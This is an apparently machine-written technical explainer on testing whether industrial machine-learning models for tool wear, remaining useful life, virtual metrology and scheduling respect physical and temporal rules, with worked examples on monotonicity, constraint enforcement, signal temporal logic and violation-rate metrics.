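# Checking that industrial machine-learning models obey physical and temporal rules

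## What the models predict and the rules they can break

An industrial predictive model is a program that estimates a quantity in a factory or process plant from data the plant already records, such as vibration, cutting force, temperature, electric current or machine settings. Engineers now build many of these models by machine learning. They collect past records in which the quantity is known, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs are close to the known values on average. Plant staff use the estimates to decide when to change a tool, stop a machine for repair, inspect a product or start the next job.

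The quantities these models predict obey rules. Wear on a cutting edge does not reverse, and a machine that holds one part at a time cannot work on two at once. A *rule* (engineers also say *constraint*) is a statement about the physical process that every prediction must satisfy, with the conditions under which it applies. A *violation* is a prediction, or a pair of successive predictions, that breaks a rule. Ordinary training does not include the rules, so a model can fit its data well and still predict something impossible.

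### Kinds of model

A wear estimator uses sensor signals to estimate how worn a tool is. The usual measure is flank wear, the width of the worn strip on the face of the tool that rubs against the freshly cut surface. *A Feature-Engineering-Based Machine Learning Approach for Cutter Flank Wear Prediction* (Mielgo, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an estimator built for a data competition. Each cutting insert made 26 consecutive cuts in stainless steel while an accelerometer, an acoustic-emission sensor and the machine's controller recorded data. The experimenters measured the wear after only six of the 26 cuts, and the competitors had six tools to train on. The team reduced the signals to 14 features, fed them to a small neural network and came fourth. On the training tools, the root-mean-square error was about 17 for the wear added in cuts 17 to 21, partly because one tool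 had anomalous signals, and between 3 and 7 in the other intervals.

Other models estimate *remaining useful life*, the time or number of cycles left before a component reaches its failure limit. *Physics-Informed Condition Monitoring of SiC Power Modules* (Scarpa, Kusmenko and colleagues, 2026) does this for the silicon carbide modules that switch current in electric cars. Under the industry's qualification standard, a module has failed once its on-state voltage drop has risen by 5 percent. The paper's networks output the fraction of life already used, from 0 for a new module to 1 at failure. A predicted fraction of 0.6 at cycle 30,000 therefore implies a total life of 50,000 cycles, with 20,000 left.

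Quality predictors estimate a property of the product from the conditions under which the plant made it. In chip manufacturing, this is called virtual metrology. According to *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026), a typical model predicts film thickness or etch depth from equipment sensors because factories physically measure only a sample of their wafers. The data can be very scarce, and *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026) uses data from about fourteen fabrication runs.

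A soft sensor infers a process variable that is hard to measure from others that are easy to measure (*KANS*, 2025), and so stands in for a physical instrument. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026), a review of 212 studies, describes a virtual flow meter for an axial piston pump. A neural network predicts the rapid ripple in the pump's flow, and engineers use the ripple to diagnose faults. *Spatio-Temporal Consistent Soft Sensor Modeling and Monitoring of Thermal Power Plants* (2025) applies soft sensors to power stations.

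Models used in scheduling predict how long jobs take. Given a part, a machine and perhaps an operator, such a model might predict that milling a housing will take 50 minutes. A separate scheduling program uses that prediction to assign each job a machine and a start time.

### Why a small average error does not keep a model within the rules

Most of these models learn by minimising an average error such as

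$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat y_i-y_i)^2,$$

where $y_i$ is a measured value and $\hat y_i$ the prediction for it. Shuffling the examples leaves this sum unchanged, so it carries no information about which prediction came before which. Suppose a tool's true wear is 0.16 mm and then 0.17 mm. One model predicts 0.17 and 0.18; another predicts 0.17 and 0.16. Every error is 0.01 mm, and the two models score exactly the same, although the second one has the tool growing less worn as it cuts.

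The following six successive predictions for one milling tool show the same fault over a longer period. Nobody changed the tool during this time, and the plant replaces tools at 0.30 mm of wear.

| Reading | Predicted flank wear (mm) | Change from previous reading (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | – |
| 2 | 0.14 | +0.04 |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.18 | +0.06 |
| 5 | 0.17 | −0.01 |
| 6 | 0.24 | +0.07 |

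The limit is realistic, since Schibsdat, Wu and colleagues also count a turning tool as failed at a maximum flank wear of 300 µm in *A novel data concept for cutting processes through comprehensive experimental setup*. Each of the six values is plausible on its own, but the sequence is impossible because the predicted wear falls twice.

Noise alone can make predicted wear fall from one reading to the next. *Tool wear prediction in milling process using physics-informed machine learning* (Pashmforoush, Ebrahimi Araghizad and Budak, 2025) reports a root-mean-square wear error below 8 µm, which is a good result. Suppose a model's errors are normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 8 µm, and are independent between readings. The error in the predicted change between two readings then has a standard deviation of $8\sqrt{2}\approx 11.3$ µm. If the tool really wears by 20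 µm between readings, predicted wear falls in about 4 percent of pairs. If it wears by only 5 µm, predicted wear falls in about 33 percent. The same model therefore breaks the rule more often when the plant takes readings more often. In practice, errors tend to persist from one reading to the next, which makes falls rarer than this. A more elaborate model may not help much. *Effects of Tool Wear on the Surface Texture in Turning* (2026) compared three multivariate models on twelve tools and found no significant gain over a single surface parameter; the remaining unexplained variation was essentially measurement noise.

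Many models also treat each moment as a separate problem. The simplest network that Scarpa and colleagues tested maps the measurements of one cycle to a life estimate, without using data from earlier cycles. In *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction*, Yan, Sarabi and colleagues (2026) observe that remaining-life models often take successive windows of sensor data as separate training examples. In *Tool wear prediction through a physics-assisted method using few-sensor monitoring data*, Mao, Luo and Zhang (2025) attribute the fluctuation of wear predictions over time to models that map signals to wear values and leave out the law that wear only increases.

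Plants try hard to avoid failures, so records of machines close to breakdown are rare, but the usual way of labelling data for remaining life needs a complete *trajectory*, the whole sequence of measurements from new to replaced. Averages over mostly healthy machines give little information about the last few hours of a worn one. Predictions can also go wrong when a plant uses a model outside the range of its training data. The experiments that Schibsdat and colleagues planned cover cutting speeds from 80 to 320 metres per minute. A network trained on them would still return a number at 400, but without any measurements at that speed to support it, and the number could be negative. Braun and colleagues list poor extrapolation and implausible predictions among the main limitations of purely data-driven models.

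### Feasibility, capacity and time

Rules of *physical feasibility* describe which values can exist at all. The simplest are bounds: flank wear is never negative, and a mass fraction lies between 0 and 1. Balances tie several values together. In a distillation column at steady state, a feed flow $F$ splits into a top product $D$ and a bottom product $B$, so

$$F=D+B,\qquad Fz_i=Dy_i+Bx_i,\qquad \sum_i y_i=\sum_i x_i=1,$$

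where $z_i$, $y_i$ and $x_i$ are the fractions of component $i$ in the feed, the top product and the bottom product. An energy balance has the same form: $Fh_F+Q_{\text{in}}=Dh_D+Bh_B+Q_{\text{out}}$, with $h$ for the energy carried per unit of flow and $Q$ for heat added or removed. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) imposes six mass and energy balances on a network that models the separation of two refrigerants. The conditions attached to such rules matter. While a column is starting up it accumulates material, and $F=D+B$ is false. In the plant model of *Superstructure Optimization with Embedded Neural Networks for Sustainable Aviation Fuel Production* (2025), the fractions in a stream must sum to one only when the unit it belongs to is running.

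*Capacity limits* restrict how much a resource can do at once. For machine $m$ at any time $t$,

$$\sum_j q_{jm}\,a_{jm}(t)\le C_m,$$

where $a_{jm}(t)$ is 1 while job $j$ occupies the machine and 0 otherwise, $q_{jm}$ is the room the job takes up, and $C_m$ is the machine's capacity. For a milling machine that holds one part, $q$ and $C$ are both 1. A predicted duration of 50 minutes breaks no capacity rule by itself. The violation appears when a schedule starts that job at 9:00 and another on the same machine at 9:40. In a chemical plant, capacity is a rate of production, so for a unit already built it puts a ceiling on the output that a model may predict.

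*Temporal rules* connect values at different times. They concern order, irreversibility and speed:

$$s_k\ge s_j+p_j,\qquad \hat w_{t+1}\ge \hat w_t,\qquad |\hat y_{t+1}-\hat y_t|\le r_{\max}\,\Delta t.$$

The order rule requires job $k$ to start only after job $j$, which began at $s_j$ and lasts $p_j$, has finished. The irreversibility rule requires that predicted wear $\hat w$ never fall while the same tool is in the machine. This is an example of *monotonicity*, the property of only rising or only falling. The speed rule limits how much a quantity can change over an interval $\Delta t$. For instance, the temperature of a large furnace cannot jump by 200 degrees in a second.

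Monotonicity is surprisingly awkward to apply to remaining useful life. The true value falls by exactly one cycle with every cycle of operation, and *Degradation Modeling and Prognostic Analysis Under Unknown Failure Modes* (2024) concludes that the predictions should fall steadily as well. But a prediction is usually an expected value, and Yan and colleagues make the weaker requirement that today's forecast equal one cycle plus the *average* of the forecasts that could follow. If a machine has a forecast of 100 cycles, and the next reading is equally likely to show mild or serious damage, forecasts of 119 cycles in the mild case and 79 in the serious case would meet this requirement, since their average is 99. The forecast would then be right to rise by 19 cycles in the mild case. A rule that holds for a physical quantity does not necessarily hold for the best available estimate of it, so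 whoever writes the rule has to decide which of the two it applies to.

### Rules about inputs and rules along time

Engineers often state their knowledge as a rule about an input: with everything else equal, a higher cutting force never means less wear. For a model $\hat w(x_1,\dots,x_d)$ this reads

$$\frac{\partial \hat w}{\partial x_i}\ge 0,$$

whereas the rule along time is $\hat w_{t+1}\ge\hat w_t$. Scarpa and colleagues write out both forms. They apply the input form to the networks without a running memory and offer the time form as an option for the one that carries a memory from cycle to cycle.

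It is tempting to think that the first form delivers the second, since force tends to rise as a tool wears. It does not when several inputs change together. Consider a deliberately simple estimator that computes wear in millimetres from the cutting force $F$ in newtons and the feed $f$, the distance in millimetres that the tool advances per tooth:

$$\hat w = 0.0005\,F-0.6\,f.$$

The minus sign makes sense because a larger feed itself raises the force, and the model has to subtract that part. More force at the same feed always raises the predicted wear, so the input rule holds everywhere. At a force of 400 N and a feed of 0.10 mm, the predicted wear is $0.20-0.06=0.14$ mm. If the operator then raises the feed to 0.15 mm and the force rises to 420 N, the prediction becomes $0.21-0.09=0.12$ mm, which is the first fall in the table above.

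The input rule would guarantee the time rule if predicted wear never fell when any input rose, and no input ever decreased during the tool's life. Scarpa and colleagues partly meet the second condition by adding inputs that can only accumulate, such as the summed temperature swings a module has gone through. But their networks also take in the load current and the voltage drop, which can rise or fall.

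A model can also obey the time rule while breaking the input rule. The estimator $\hat w=0.01\,n-0.0001\,F$, where $n$ is the number of cuts, predicts less wear as the force $F$ rises, when it should predict more. Its predictions still increase with every cut as long as the force rises by less than 100 N per cut. An engineer can test a time rule with only the log of predictions and a record of tool changes. Testing an input rule requires running the model on pairs of inputs that differ in one value, and the plant will never have produced most of these pairs.

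### Soft and hard constraints

A *soft constraint* is a rule that training encourages but does not guarantee, usually through a *penalty*, an extra term in the training objective that grows with the size of the violations. A *hard constraint* is a rule that the model's structure or a final correction step guarantees to within numerical tolerance. One such correction is *projection*, which replaces a forbidden prediction with the nearest permitted one.

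In the refrigerant study, an unconstrained network had a lower mean squared error than the network with hard constraints, but it broke the balances. A network trained with a penalty broke them by less, but still by too much to count as physically consistent. The hard-constrained network kept every violation to about one part in a million. On this problem, an engineer who chose by mean squared error alone would have picked the unconstrained network, even though its predictions don't conserve material.

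A hard constraint is not always the right choice, partly because it enforces a rule even when the rule is false. *Degradation Modeling and Prognostic Analysis* starts with a strict requirement that predicted remaining life must fall, then relaxes it to a penalty, on the grounds that a strictly constrained model would have too little flexibility to handle random degradation and sensor noise. The 2024 study instead tunes the weight of the penalty.

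### What a violation reveals without a measurement

In production, the true value usually arrives late or never. Karandikar, Schmitz and Smith, in *Physics-guided logistic classification for tool life modeling and process parameter optimization*, point out that a typical plant can measure wear directly only when it replaces the tool. Checking earlier means interrupting the process, as *Data-driven tool wear prediction in milling, based on a process-integrated single-sensor approach* (2024) notes. A wear model can therefore drift unnoticed for the whole life of a tool, or for much longer if the plant discards old tools without measuring them.

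A violation can be detected without such a label, so nobody has to take the tool out to measure it. If predicted wear drops from 0.14 to 0.12 mm and the true wear has not dropped, the two errors must add up to at least 0.02 mm, so at least one of the predictions is off by 0.01 mm or more. The drop doesn't show which prediction is wrong. The reasoning also depends on the condition attached to the rule. If somebody fitted a new tool and forgot to log it, the drop may be correct. Software can run this comparison on every prediction before anyone acts on it, as a *runtime check*.

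The absence of violations is much weaker evidence. A model that returned 0.10 mm at every reading would satisfy the lower bound, never fall and never change too fast, even as the tool wore past its limit and began to spoil parts. More sophisticated models can fail in the same way. Braun and colleagues warn that many constraints apply only from one step to the next and do not guarantee a realistic trajectory. For example, a battery model can correctly predict a decline at every step but miss the sudden steepening that ends the battery's useful life. They add that enforcing only part of the physics can make a model look physically sound in the very conditions where the omitted part dominates.

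## Finding the rules and testing whether they are true

A violation counts against a model only if the rule is true under the conditions in which the model made its prediction. If the rule is false, a check will flag correct predictions, and a model trained to obey it will learn something wrong. Engineers therefore need to know where a rule came from and how to tell if it is wrong.

### Where rules come from

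Geometry and physical laws, such as the conservation of mass, give the most dependable rules, but many useful engineering laws are approximations. Braun and colleagues describe a wind-turbine model by Yucesan and Viana that adds up bearing fatigue with the Palmgren–Miner rule, under which each period of load uses up a share of the bearing's life. The total cannot fall, because no share is negative. The size of each share is an empirical estimate, so the direction of change is more reliable than the amount.

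Machine specifications list a machine's part capacity, spindle speed and motor power. They are usually accurate for the machine as delivered, but a rebuild can make them out of date. Some describe what the manufacturer permits rather than what is physically possible. For example, a motor may briefly draw more than its rated power, and a rule that treats the rating as a physical maximum would then reject correct predictions.

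Process experts know things that aren't in any manual, such as whether a longer cutting time makes a surface smoother. This knowledge is most valuable when data are scarce, but some of it is wrong, and an expert can't always tell which part.

Software can also mine rules from past data. In *TRACESYNTH*, Sehgal, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this with event logs from an operating system's kernel. Their program recorded which events followed one another, the shortest and longest delays, the processor cores on which each type of event ran, and the values that accompanied it. It treated anything outside these records as forbidden. If an event never ran on core 3 in the logs, for example, the rules barred it from core 3, even if the system allows it. The team used the rules to repair artificial logs, then trained a model on a mixture of real and artificial logs to predict the next event. Compared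 with leaving the artificial logs unrepaired, repair raised the model's score in 11 of 18 tests, by at most 1.7 percentage points, and lowered it in six, once by 14.2 points. The team regards that drop as an anomaly.

A factory would face the same difficulty. If a plant has cut only aluminium, the fastest tool wear in its records is a poor upper limit for wear once it starts cutting steel. Mining can also produce formulas that describe past faults, which are useful for diagnosis but are not conditions that every prediction must satisfy. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2024), a survey, describes a program by Chen and colleagues that searches for the logical formula that best fits labelled fault data from a furnace.

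### An expert corrects a model of brushing

In *Capturing and incorporating expert knowledge into machine learning models for quality prediction* (2022), Link, Poursanidis and colleagues presented an early method for turning an expert's knowledge into exact rules. They studied the grinding of metal surfaces with rotating brushes whose plastic filaments contain abrasive grit. They wanted to predict the roughness of the finished surface from five settings and had 125 roughness measurements, ranging from 0.14 to 0.30 µm.

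They began by fitting an ordinary polynomial of degree three to the data, without any rules. An expert then had to judge its shape, which is hard to do for a function of five inputs. To help, the software chose two combinations of settings from a grid, one with the smallest total distance from the measurements and one with the largest. It drew five curves through each, varying one setting per curve. The first set showed the model where the data supported it most, and the second showed it in a corner of the permitted range, where it was largely extrapolating. The expert could also explore other curves with sliders.

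The expert found predictions of roughness well below anything brushing can achieve, and a curve for workpiece speed that bent the wrong way. The expert then drew the shapes that the model ought to have, and the team translated them into mathematics. Roughness had to stay between 0.1 and 0.5 µm everywhere, and each input received its own rule:

| Input | Range in the data | Required effect on predicted roughness |
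|---|---|---|
| Grit size (mesh) | 400–800 | Never falls as the value rises |
| Cutting time | 15–480 s | Never rises, and is convex |
| Brush speed | 1,000–2,500 rev/min | Convex, with limited rebound |
| Workpiece speed | 100–1,000 rev/min | Convex, with limited rebound |
| Cutting depth | 0.25–1.0 mm | Convex |

A curve is convex if its slope never decreases. For cutting time, this means that brushing smooths the surface quickly at first and more slowly later. The rebound rule limits how far a curve may climb again after its lowest point. If the input runs from $a$ to $b$ and the lowest prediction on the way is $\hat y^*$, the rule is

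$$\hat y(b)-\hat y^*\le \tfrac12\,\bigl(\hat y(a)-\hat y^*\bigr).$$

A curve that starts at 0.30 µm and dips to 0.20 may therefore end no higher than 0.25.

The first row of the table shows how easily someone copying a rule can reverse it. The study lists this input as the grit diameter, expressed as a mesh size. A higher mesh number normally means a *finer* grain, so "roughness rises with diameter" and "roughness rises with mesh number" are opposite rules. An engineer who reuses the rule has to check whether higher values mean coarser or finer grit.

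In the last step, the team fitted a new polynomial of degree four that had to obey all these rules. The expert can then inspect the new model and add any rule still missing, and the team repeats the fit.

### Enforcing a rule at infinitely many points

The new fit minimises the squared error over the polynomial's coefficients $\mathbf w$, subject to the rules. For cutting time $t_c$, one of them is

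$$\frac{\partial \hat y_{\mathbf w}}{\partial t_c}(\mathbf x)\le 0\quad\text{for all }\mathbf x\in X,$$

where $X$ is the whole range of settings. Since $X$ contains infinitely many points, this is infinitely many constraints, and no solver can take them one by one. Adaptive discretisation gets around this by imposing the rule at a few points, looking for the place where the fitted model breaks it most, adding that place to the list and fitting again.

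To illustrate the procedure with one input, let $x$ be cutting time, scaled from 0 to 1, and let the measured roughness be 0.30, 0.20 and 0.22 µm at $x=0$, $0.5$ and $1$. The model is $\hat y=w_0+w_1x+w_2x^2$, and its slope $w_1+2w_2x$ must never be positive.

1. Impose the rule only at $x=0$. The best fit is $\hat y=0.30-0.32x+0.24x^2$, which passes through all three measurements.
2. Search for the worst violation. The slope is $-0.32$ at $x=0$ but $+0.16$ at $x=1$, so add $x=1$ to the list.
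3. Fit again. The best model is now about $\hat y=0.294-0.185x+0.092x^2$. Its slope rises from $-0.185$ to zero and is never positive, so the procedure stops.

Two points were enough to enforce the rule on the whole interval. The new model misses the middle measurement by about 0.025 µm because it obeys the rule.

von Kurnatowski, Schmid and colleagues (2020), in *Compensating data shortages in manufacturing with monotonicity knowledge*, had applied this idea to glass bending and the press hardening of sheet metal. At any fixed point, the slope of a polynomial is a linear function of its coefficients, so each new fit is a standard problem that a solver finishes in seconds. The search for the worst violation is harder because the slope can have several local minima. The 2020 version accepted small violations, amounting to a change in the wrong direction of at most 1 percent of the output's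 range across the full range of an input. It also made a final check on a fixed grid with 20 values per input. For five inputs such a grid has 3.2 million points, and the check still leaves the gaps between them untested.

The brushing study used a stronger algorithm from *Approximate solutions of convex semi-infinite optimization problems in finitely many iterations* (Schmid and Poursanidis, 2021). It imposes a slightly stricter rule at the chosen points, for instance a slope of at most $-\varepsilon$ where the original rule requires at most zero. Because slopes change continuously, a point that meets the stricter rule is surrounded by a neighbourhood that meets the original one, and a finite number of these neighbourhoods can cover the whole range. Schmid and Poursanidis proved that, under convexity conditions and if some model can satisfy the rules with a margin, the procedure ends after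 finitely many rounds with a model that obeys the original rule everywhere in $X$. The proof does not cover points outside $X$. The algorithm stops only when the largest value found, plus the greatest possible error of the search, is at most zero. It can also drop old points that no longer restrict the fit, which keeps each round small.

### What the rules did to accuracy

Link and colleagues compared their model with the original polynomial and with Gaussian process regression, a flexible method that often works well on small datasets. They split the data into ten parts and tested each model on the part left out of its training. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in roughness that a model explains.

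| Model | Root-mean-square error (µm) | Mean absolute error (µm) | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original polynomial | 0.0272 | 0.0205 | 0.835 |
| Polynomial with the expert's rules | 0.0260 | 0.0193 | 0.828 |
| Gaussian process | 0.0174 | 0.0142 | 0.741 |

The constrained model was no less accurate than the original polynomial. The Gaussian process had a root-mean-square error a third lower than the constrained model's, but its curve for workpiece speed was clearly not convex. It also had a lower $R^2$, which seems to contradict its lower error. This can happen when both figures are averages over ten small test sets, and it is a reason not to rely heavily on either.

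This comparison cannot show that the expert was right. The left-out measurements came from the same 125 trials, so they mostly test the models close to known settings, while the rules have the most effect far from any data. If the Gaussian process's predictions conflict with the expert's view of workpiece speed, only new brushing trials at the disputed speeds can show which is right. Link and colleagues leave a method for detecting conflicts between rules and data to future work.

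A simple way to test a rule is to fit the same type of model with and without it and measure how much worse the rule makes the fit. In the example above, the rule forced an error of 0.025 µm at one point. If repeated roughness measurements agree to within 0.005 µm, noise is unlikely to explain that error, and the engineer should question either the rule or the trial.

### Testing experts' beliefs against data

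Scaramuzza and Tamburri (2026), in *Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested what the experts told them. They worked with a company that buries power cables for offshore wind farms using a remotely operated trencher. Water jets loosen the seabed, and a guide behind them pushes the cable into it. If the force becomes too great, the guide retracts to protect the cable, but the cable may then be too shallow and need a second pass. The researchers wanted to predict sudden peaks in the load on the guide up to three minutes ahead.

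They treated physical knowledge and expert opinion differently. Geometry went straight into the preparation of the data. The front tools run about 15 metres ahead of the guide, so at 250 metres per hour the soil they have loosened reaches the guide after

$$\frac{15\ \text{m}}{4.17\ \text{m/min}}\approx 3.6\ \text{min}.$$

This arithmetic needs no testing, although the delay depends on the speed and doubles if the speed halves. The researchers did need to test expert opinion. Four experts supplied seven beliefs about what causes peaks, and the researchers turned the testable ones into inputs for a logistic regression, a simple model that estimates the probability of a peak. A positive coefficient means that peaks become more likely as the input rises. The researchers fitted the model to each cable separately and to the accumulated data, and accepted a belief only if its coefficient consistently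 had the expected sign. The first campaign, Kaskasi II, covered 42 cables in mostly sandy soil. The second, South Fork, covered 11 cables in harder and more varied ground.

| Belief about the cause of peaks | Kaskasi II | South Fork |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing the cable deeper | Confirmed | Confirmed, more strongly |
| Unsteady load shortly before | Confirmed, less stable | Confirmed, more consistent |
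| Driving faster | Not supported | – |
| Dense or cohesive soil | Inconsistent | Matters in combination with boulders |
| Boulders | Not testable | No consistent effect alone |
| Steering | Not testable | – |
| Raising the jetting tools | Not testable | – |

Three beliefs could not be tested at Kaskasi II because the uniform, boulder-free sand never produced the situations they describe. At South Fork, peaks became more likely when a high risk of boulders coincided with one of the denser soil layers. Another very dense layer appeared to prevent peaks, but the researchers looked at the cable responsible for this pattern and found that it was spurious. A program that mined rules without such an inspection might have passed this one on to the operators.

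The researchers describe the widely held belief about speed as refuted, but their own discussion supports only the narrower claim that speed did not help to predict peaks under the crews' normal habits. Crews speed up when conditions are easy, or adjust the jets first, so faster driving could raise the load and still show no effect in the records. In the same way, a machinist who slows the feed whenever a tool sounds worn could hide the effect of feed rate on wear from a plant's data. The two speed inputs also covered only changes within the last minute, so the test may have missed an effect that appears after the 3.6-minute delay. The result therefore does not establish that an operator may safely accelerate anywhere.

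Testing the beliefs improved the warnings. The model that used the confirmed beliefs gave about half as many false warnings as a model that used raw inputs, and it caught the same share of peaks. But a confirmed belief of this kind describes a tendency, and peaks sometimes fail to appear when the cable goes deeper. It should therefore be a model input, since making it a hard constraint would require much stronger evidence. It is also fair to ask whether the evidence for the convex curves in the brushing study is strong enough to justify a hard constraint.

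### When a true rule stops being true

The evidence for the wear rule is good within the life of a single tool. *Effects of Tool Wear on the Surface Texture in Turning* measured flank wear at nine stages on each of twelve tools, and it rose steadily on all of them. Each value was the mean of eight measurements along the cutting edge, which reduces random error.

The rule that wear never decreases does not apply across a tool change. In *Data-driven tool wear prediction in milling, based on a process-integrated single-sensor approach*, the experimenters fitted a new tool once flank wear reached 0.2 mm, and wear started again from near zero. Recorded wear can also drop when only part of the tool is replaced. *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026) uses two public datasets. One records wear as the largest value on three cutting edges,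 and the other comes from a face mill with six separate inserts. If a plant records the largest value on such a mill and replaces only the most worn insert, recorded wear drops to that of the second most worn. The rule needs an exception here too, but resetting wear to near zero would be wrong.

Measured wear can also fall while the tool stays in place, either because of measurement error or because material from the workpiece hides the edge. *Effects of Trace Elements on the Microstructural and Machinability Characteristics of Al–Si–Cu–Mg* explains the second effect for aluminium alloys.

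According to that study, small particles of hot metal stick to the cutting edge and repeatedly break away, changing the edge's shape and lowering the cutting forces. While this built-up edge covers part of the worn strip, an optical measurement of the wear could be too small, and an estimator that relies on force could report less wear because the cutting forces are lower. *On the Machinability of an Al-63%SiC Metal Matrix Composite* reports adhered material and a regrown edge on every tool examined. The built-up edge disappears at higher speeds or feeds.

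A battery's capacity falls as it ages but can partly recover, so a rule that capacity never rises would be wrong. *A conditional random field based feature learning framework for battery capacity prediction* uses NASA records of four lithium-ion cells repeatedly charged and discharged at room temperature. Their capacity declines overall but jumps at several points, which the paper attributes to regeneration. In *Health diagnosis and recuperation of aged Li-ion batteries with data analytics* (2023), cycling had reduced a cell's capacity from 1.5 to about 1.0 ampere-hours, and rest restored some of it before the recovery levelled off. One cause of such recoveries is lithium that drifts slowly into and out of the part of the anode that extends beyond the cathode. A sound rule would allow a limited rise after a rest or apply only to permanent capacity loss.

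The vibration used to monitor a bearing can weaken even as the damage grows. Li, Li and Yu (2019), in *A Novel Health Indicator Based on Cointegration for Rolling Bearings’ Run-To-Failure Process*, examined a bearing that ran until its outer ring failed and yielded 982 usable vibration samples. The average strength of the vibration rose until about sample 700 as the defect developed. It then fell in two stages, which ended at about samples 823 and 900, before climbing towards failure. It fell because the rolling elements had flattened the rough edges of the defect, which weakened each impact. An engineer who compared the vibration in samples 703 and 775 would have judged the bearing to be more damaged at the earlier one. Only two of the eleven bearings in the study showed this smoothing distinctly, so a rule that vibration never falls could pass tests on several bearings and fail on the next.

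The effect also depends on which frequencies the engineer measures. *RULSurv* (2024) describes the same flattening as an increase in vibration at lower frequencies. *Constraint-Guided Learning of Data-driven Health Indicator Models* takes another approach.

One 2025 study required a bearing's health estimate to follow a pattern based on trends in vibration energy, and tested this rule on one public dataset. Forcing an indicator to be monotonic can discard information. *Optimized Spectral Fault Receptive Fields for Diagnosis-Informed Prognosis* (2025) found that highly monotonic indicators often predicted remaining life poorly, while one informative indicator rose and fell in a triangular shape. It is safer to require that damage never decreases and to let vibration rise or fall.

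### The wear rule in signal temporal logic

A rule with exceptions needs a precise notation so that different engineers program it the same way. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for statements about signals over time. The review *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026) considers it particularly promising for complex rules from maintenance experts. Its formulas combine simple comparisons, such as "wear is at least 0.1", with *and*, *or* and *not*, and with operators for time. In *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification* (2022), $\Box$ means "always" and $\Diamond$ means "eventually" within a stated interval. The language can also mix continuous and discrete signals, as in *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (2023), so one formula can use both a wear value and a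 record of tool changes.

Let $\hat w_k$ be the predicted wear at reading $k$, and let $d_k=\hat w_k-\hat w_{k-1}$ be the change since the previous reading. Let $c_k$ be 1 if somebody changed the tool between the two readings, and 0 otherwise. With a tolerance $\delta$, the wear rule for readings 1 to $K$ is

$$\varphi=\Box_{[2,K]}\,\bigl(c=1\;\lor\;d\ge-\delta\bigr).$$

In words, at every reading from the second onward, either the tool is new or predicted wear has fallen by no more than $\delta$.

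The tolerance matters because a single point can decide whether an "always" formula is true, which makes the result sensitive to noise, as *Interpretable Fault Diagnosis of Rolling Element Bearings with Temporal Logic Neural Network* (2022) points out. Suppose the noise behaves as in the earlier calculation, but with a standard deviation of 5 µm. Two measurements of an unchanged edge would break the rule half the time with no tolerance, but only about 1.7 percent of the time with $\delta=15$ µm.

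Signal temporal logic also gives a formula a score, called its robustness, which is positive if the signal satisfies the formula and negative if it does not. For this rule, the score is the smallest value of $d_k+\delta$ among the readings without a tool change. The table below contains the six predictions from the earlier example and a seventh, after which the operator fits a new tool. The tolerance is 0.015 mm.

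| Reading | Predicted wear (mm) | Tool changed? | $d_k+\delta$ (mm) | With the exception | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 0.14 | No | +0.055 | Passes | Passes |
| 3 | 0.12 | No | −0.005 | Violation | Violation |
| 4 | 0.18 | No | +0.075 | Passes | Passes |
| 5 | 0.17 | No | +0.005 | Passes | Passes |
| 6 | 0.24 | No | +0.085 | Passes | Passes |
| 7 | 0.31 | No | +0.085 | Passes | Passes |
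| 8 | 0.02 | Yes | −0.275 | Passes | Violation |

When the rule includes the exception, the score is −0.005 mm and comes from the suspicious fall at reading 3. Without the exception, the score is −0.275 mm and comes from reading 8, where the model was right. The score then no longer shows the real fault, and every record that contains a tool change fails the rule, however good the model is.

The faulty rule does more damage if the plant enforces it. If a correction step raises any prediction below the highest value so far to that value, the corrected wear can never drop below 0.31 mm after reading 7. The replacement limit is 0.30 mm, so every new tool would appear worn out at its first cut.

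The exception should not excuse everything that happens at a tool change. After a complete change, a second rule can require a low starting value, such as

$$\Box_{[2,K]}\,\bigl(c=0\;\lor\;\hat w\le 0.05\bigr),$$

with wear in millimetres. This catches a model that continues to predict the old tool's wear. It also exposes some false entries in the record of changes, which would otherwise switch the wear rule off without anyone noticing.

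The 0.015 mm tolerance applies to each step, so it allows a series of small decreases that add up to more than 0.015 mm. Predictions of 0.20, 0.19, 0.18, 0.17 and 0.16 mm would all pass, although predicted wear falls by 0.04 mm. If each prediction is instead compared with the highest value since the last tool change, the third breaks the rule because it is 0.02 mm below the first.

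## Measuring how often and how badly a model breaks a rule

Once a rule is stated precisely, with its exceptions and tolerance, an engineer can count the violations in a log of predictions. But a single count can mislead, and some of the scores researchers publish as evidence of physical behaviour barely change when a model breaks the rules.

### Rates and sizes

For the wear rule, the size of a violation at reading $k$ is the amount by which predicted wear falls:

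$$v_k=\max(0,\ \hat w_{k-1}-\hat w_k).$$

Let $E$ be the set of readings where the rule applies, which means every reading after the first except those that follow a tool change. With a tolerance $\delta$, the violation rate per step is

$$R_{\text{step}}=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{k\in E}\mathbf 1[v_k>\delta],$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The violation rate per trajectory is the share of $M$ trajectories that contain at least one violation:

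$$R_{\text{traj}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf 1\Bigl[\max_{k\in E_m}v_k>\delta\Bigr].$$

If $V$ is the set of violating steps, the mean and worst violation sizes are

$$\bar v=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{k\in V}v_k,\qquad v_{\max}=\max_{k\in V}v_k.$$

The six wear predictions from the earlier example were 0.10, 0.14, 0.12, 0.18, 0.17 and 0.24 mm. With no tolerance, 2 of the 5 steps break the rule, a rate of 40 percent. The falls are 0.02 and 0.01 mm, for a total of 0.03 mm, a mean of 0.015 mm and a worst case of 0.02 mm. With a tolerance of 0.015 mm, only the larger fall counts and the rate drops to 20 percent. Because the violation rate depends on the tolerance, it is hard to interpret unless both are reported.

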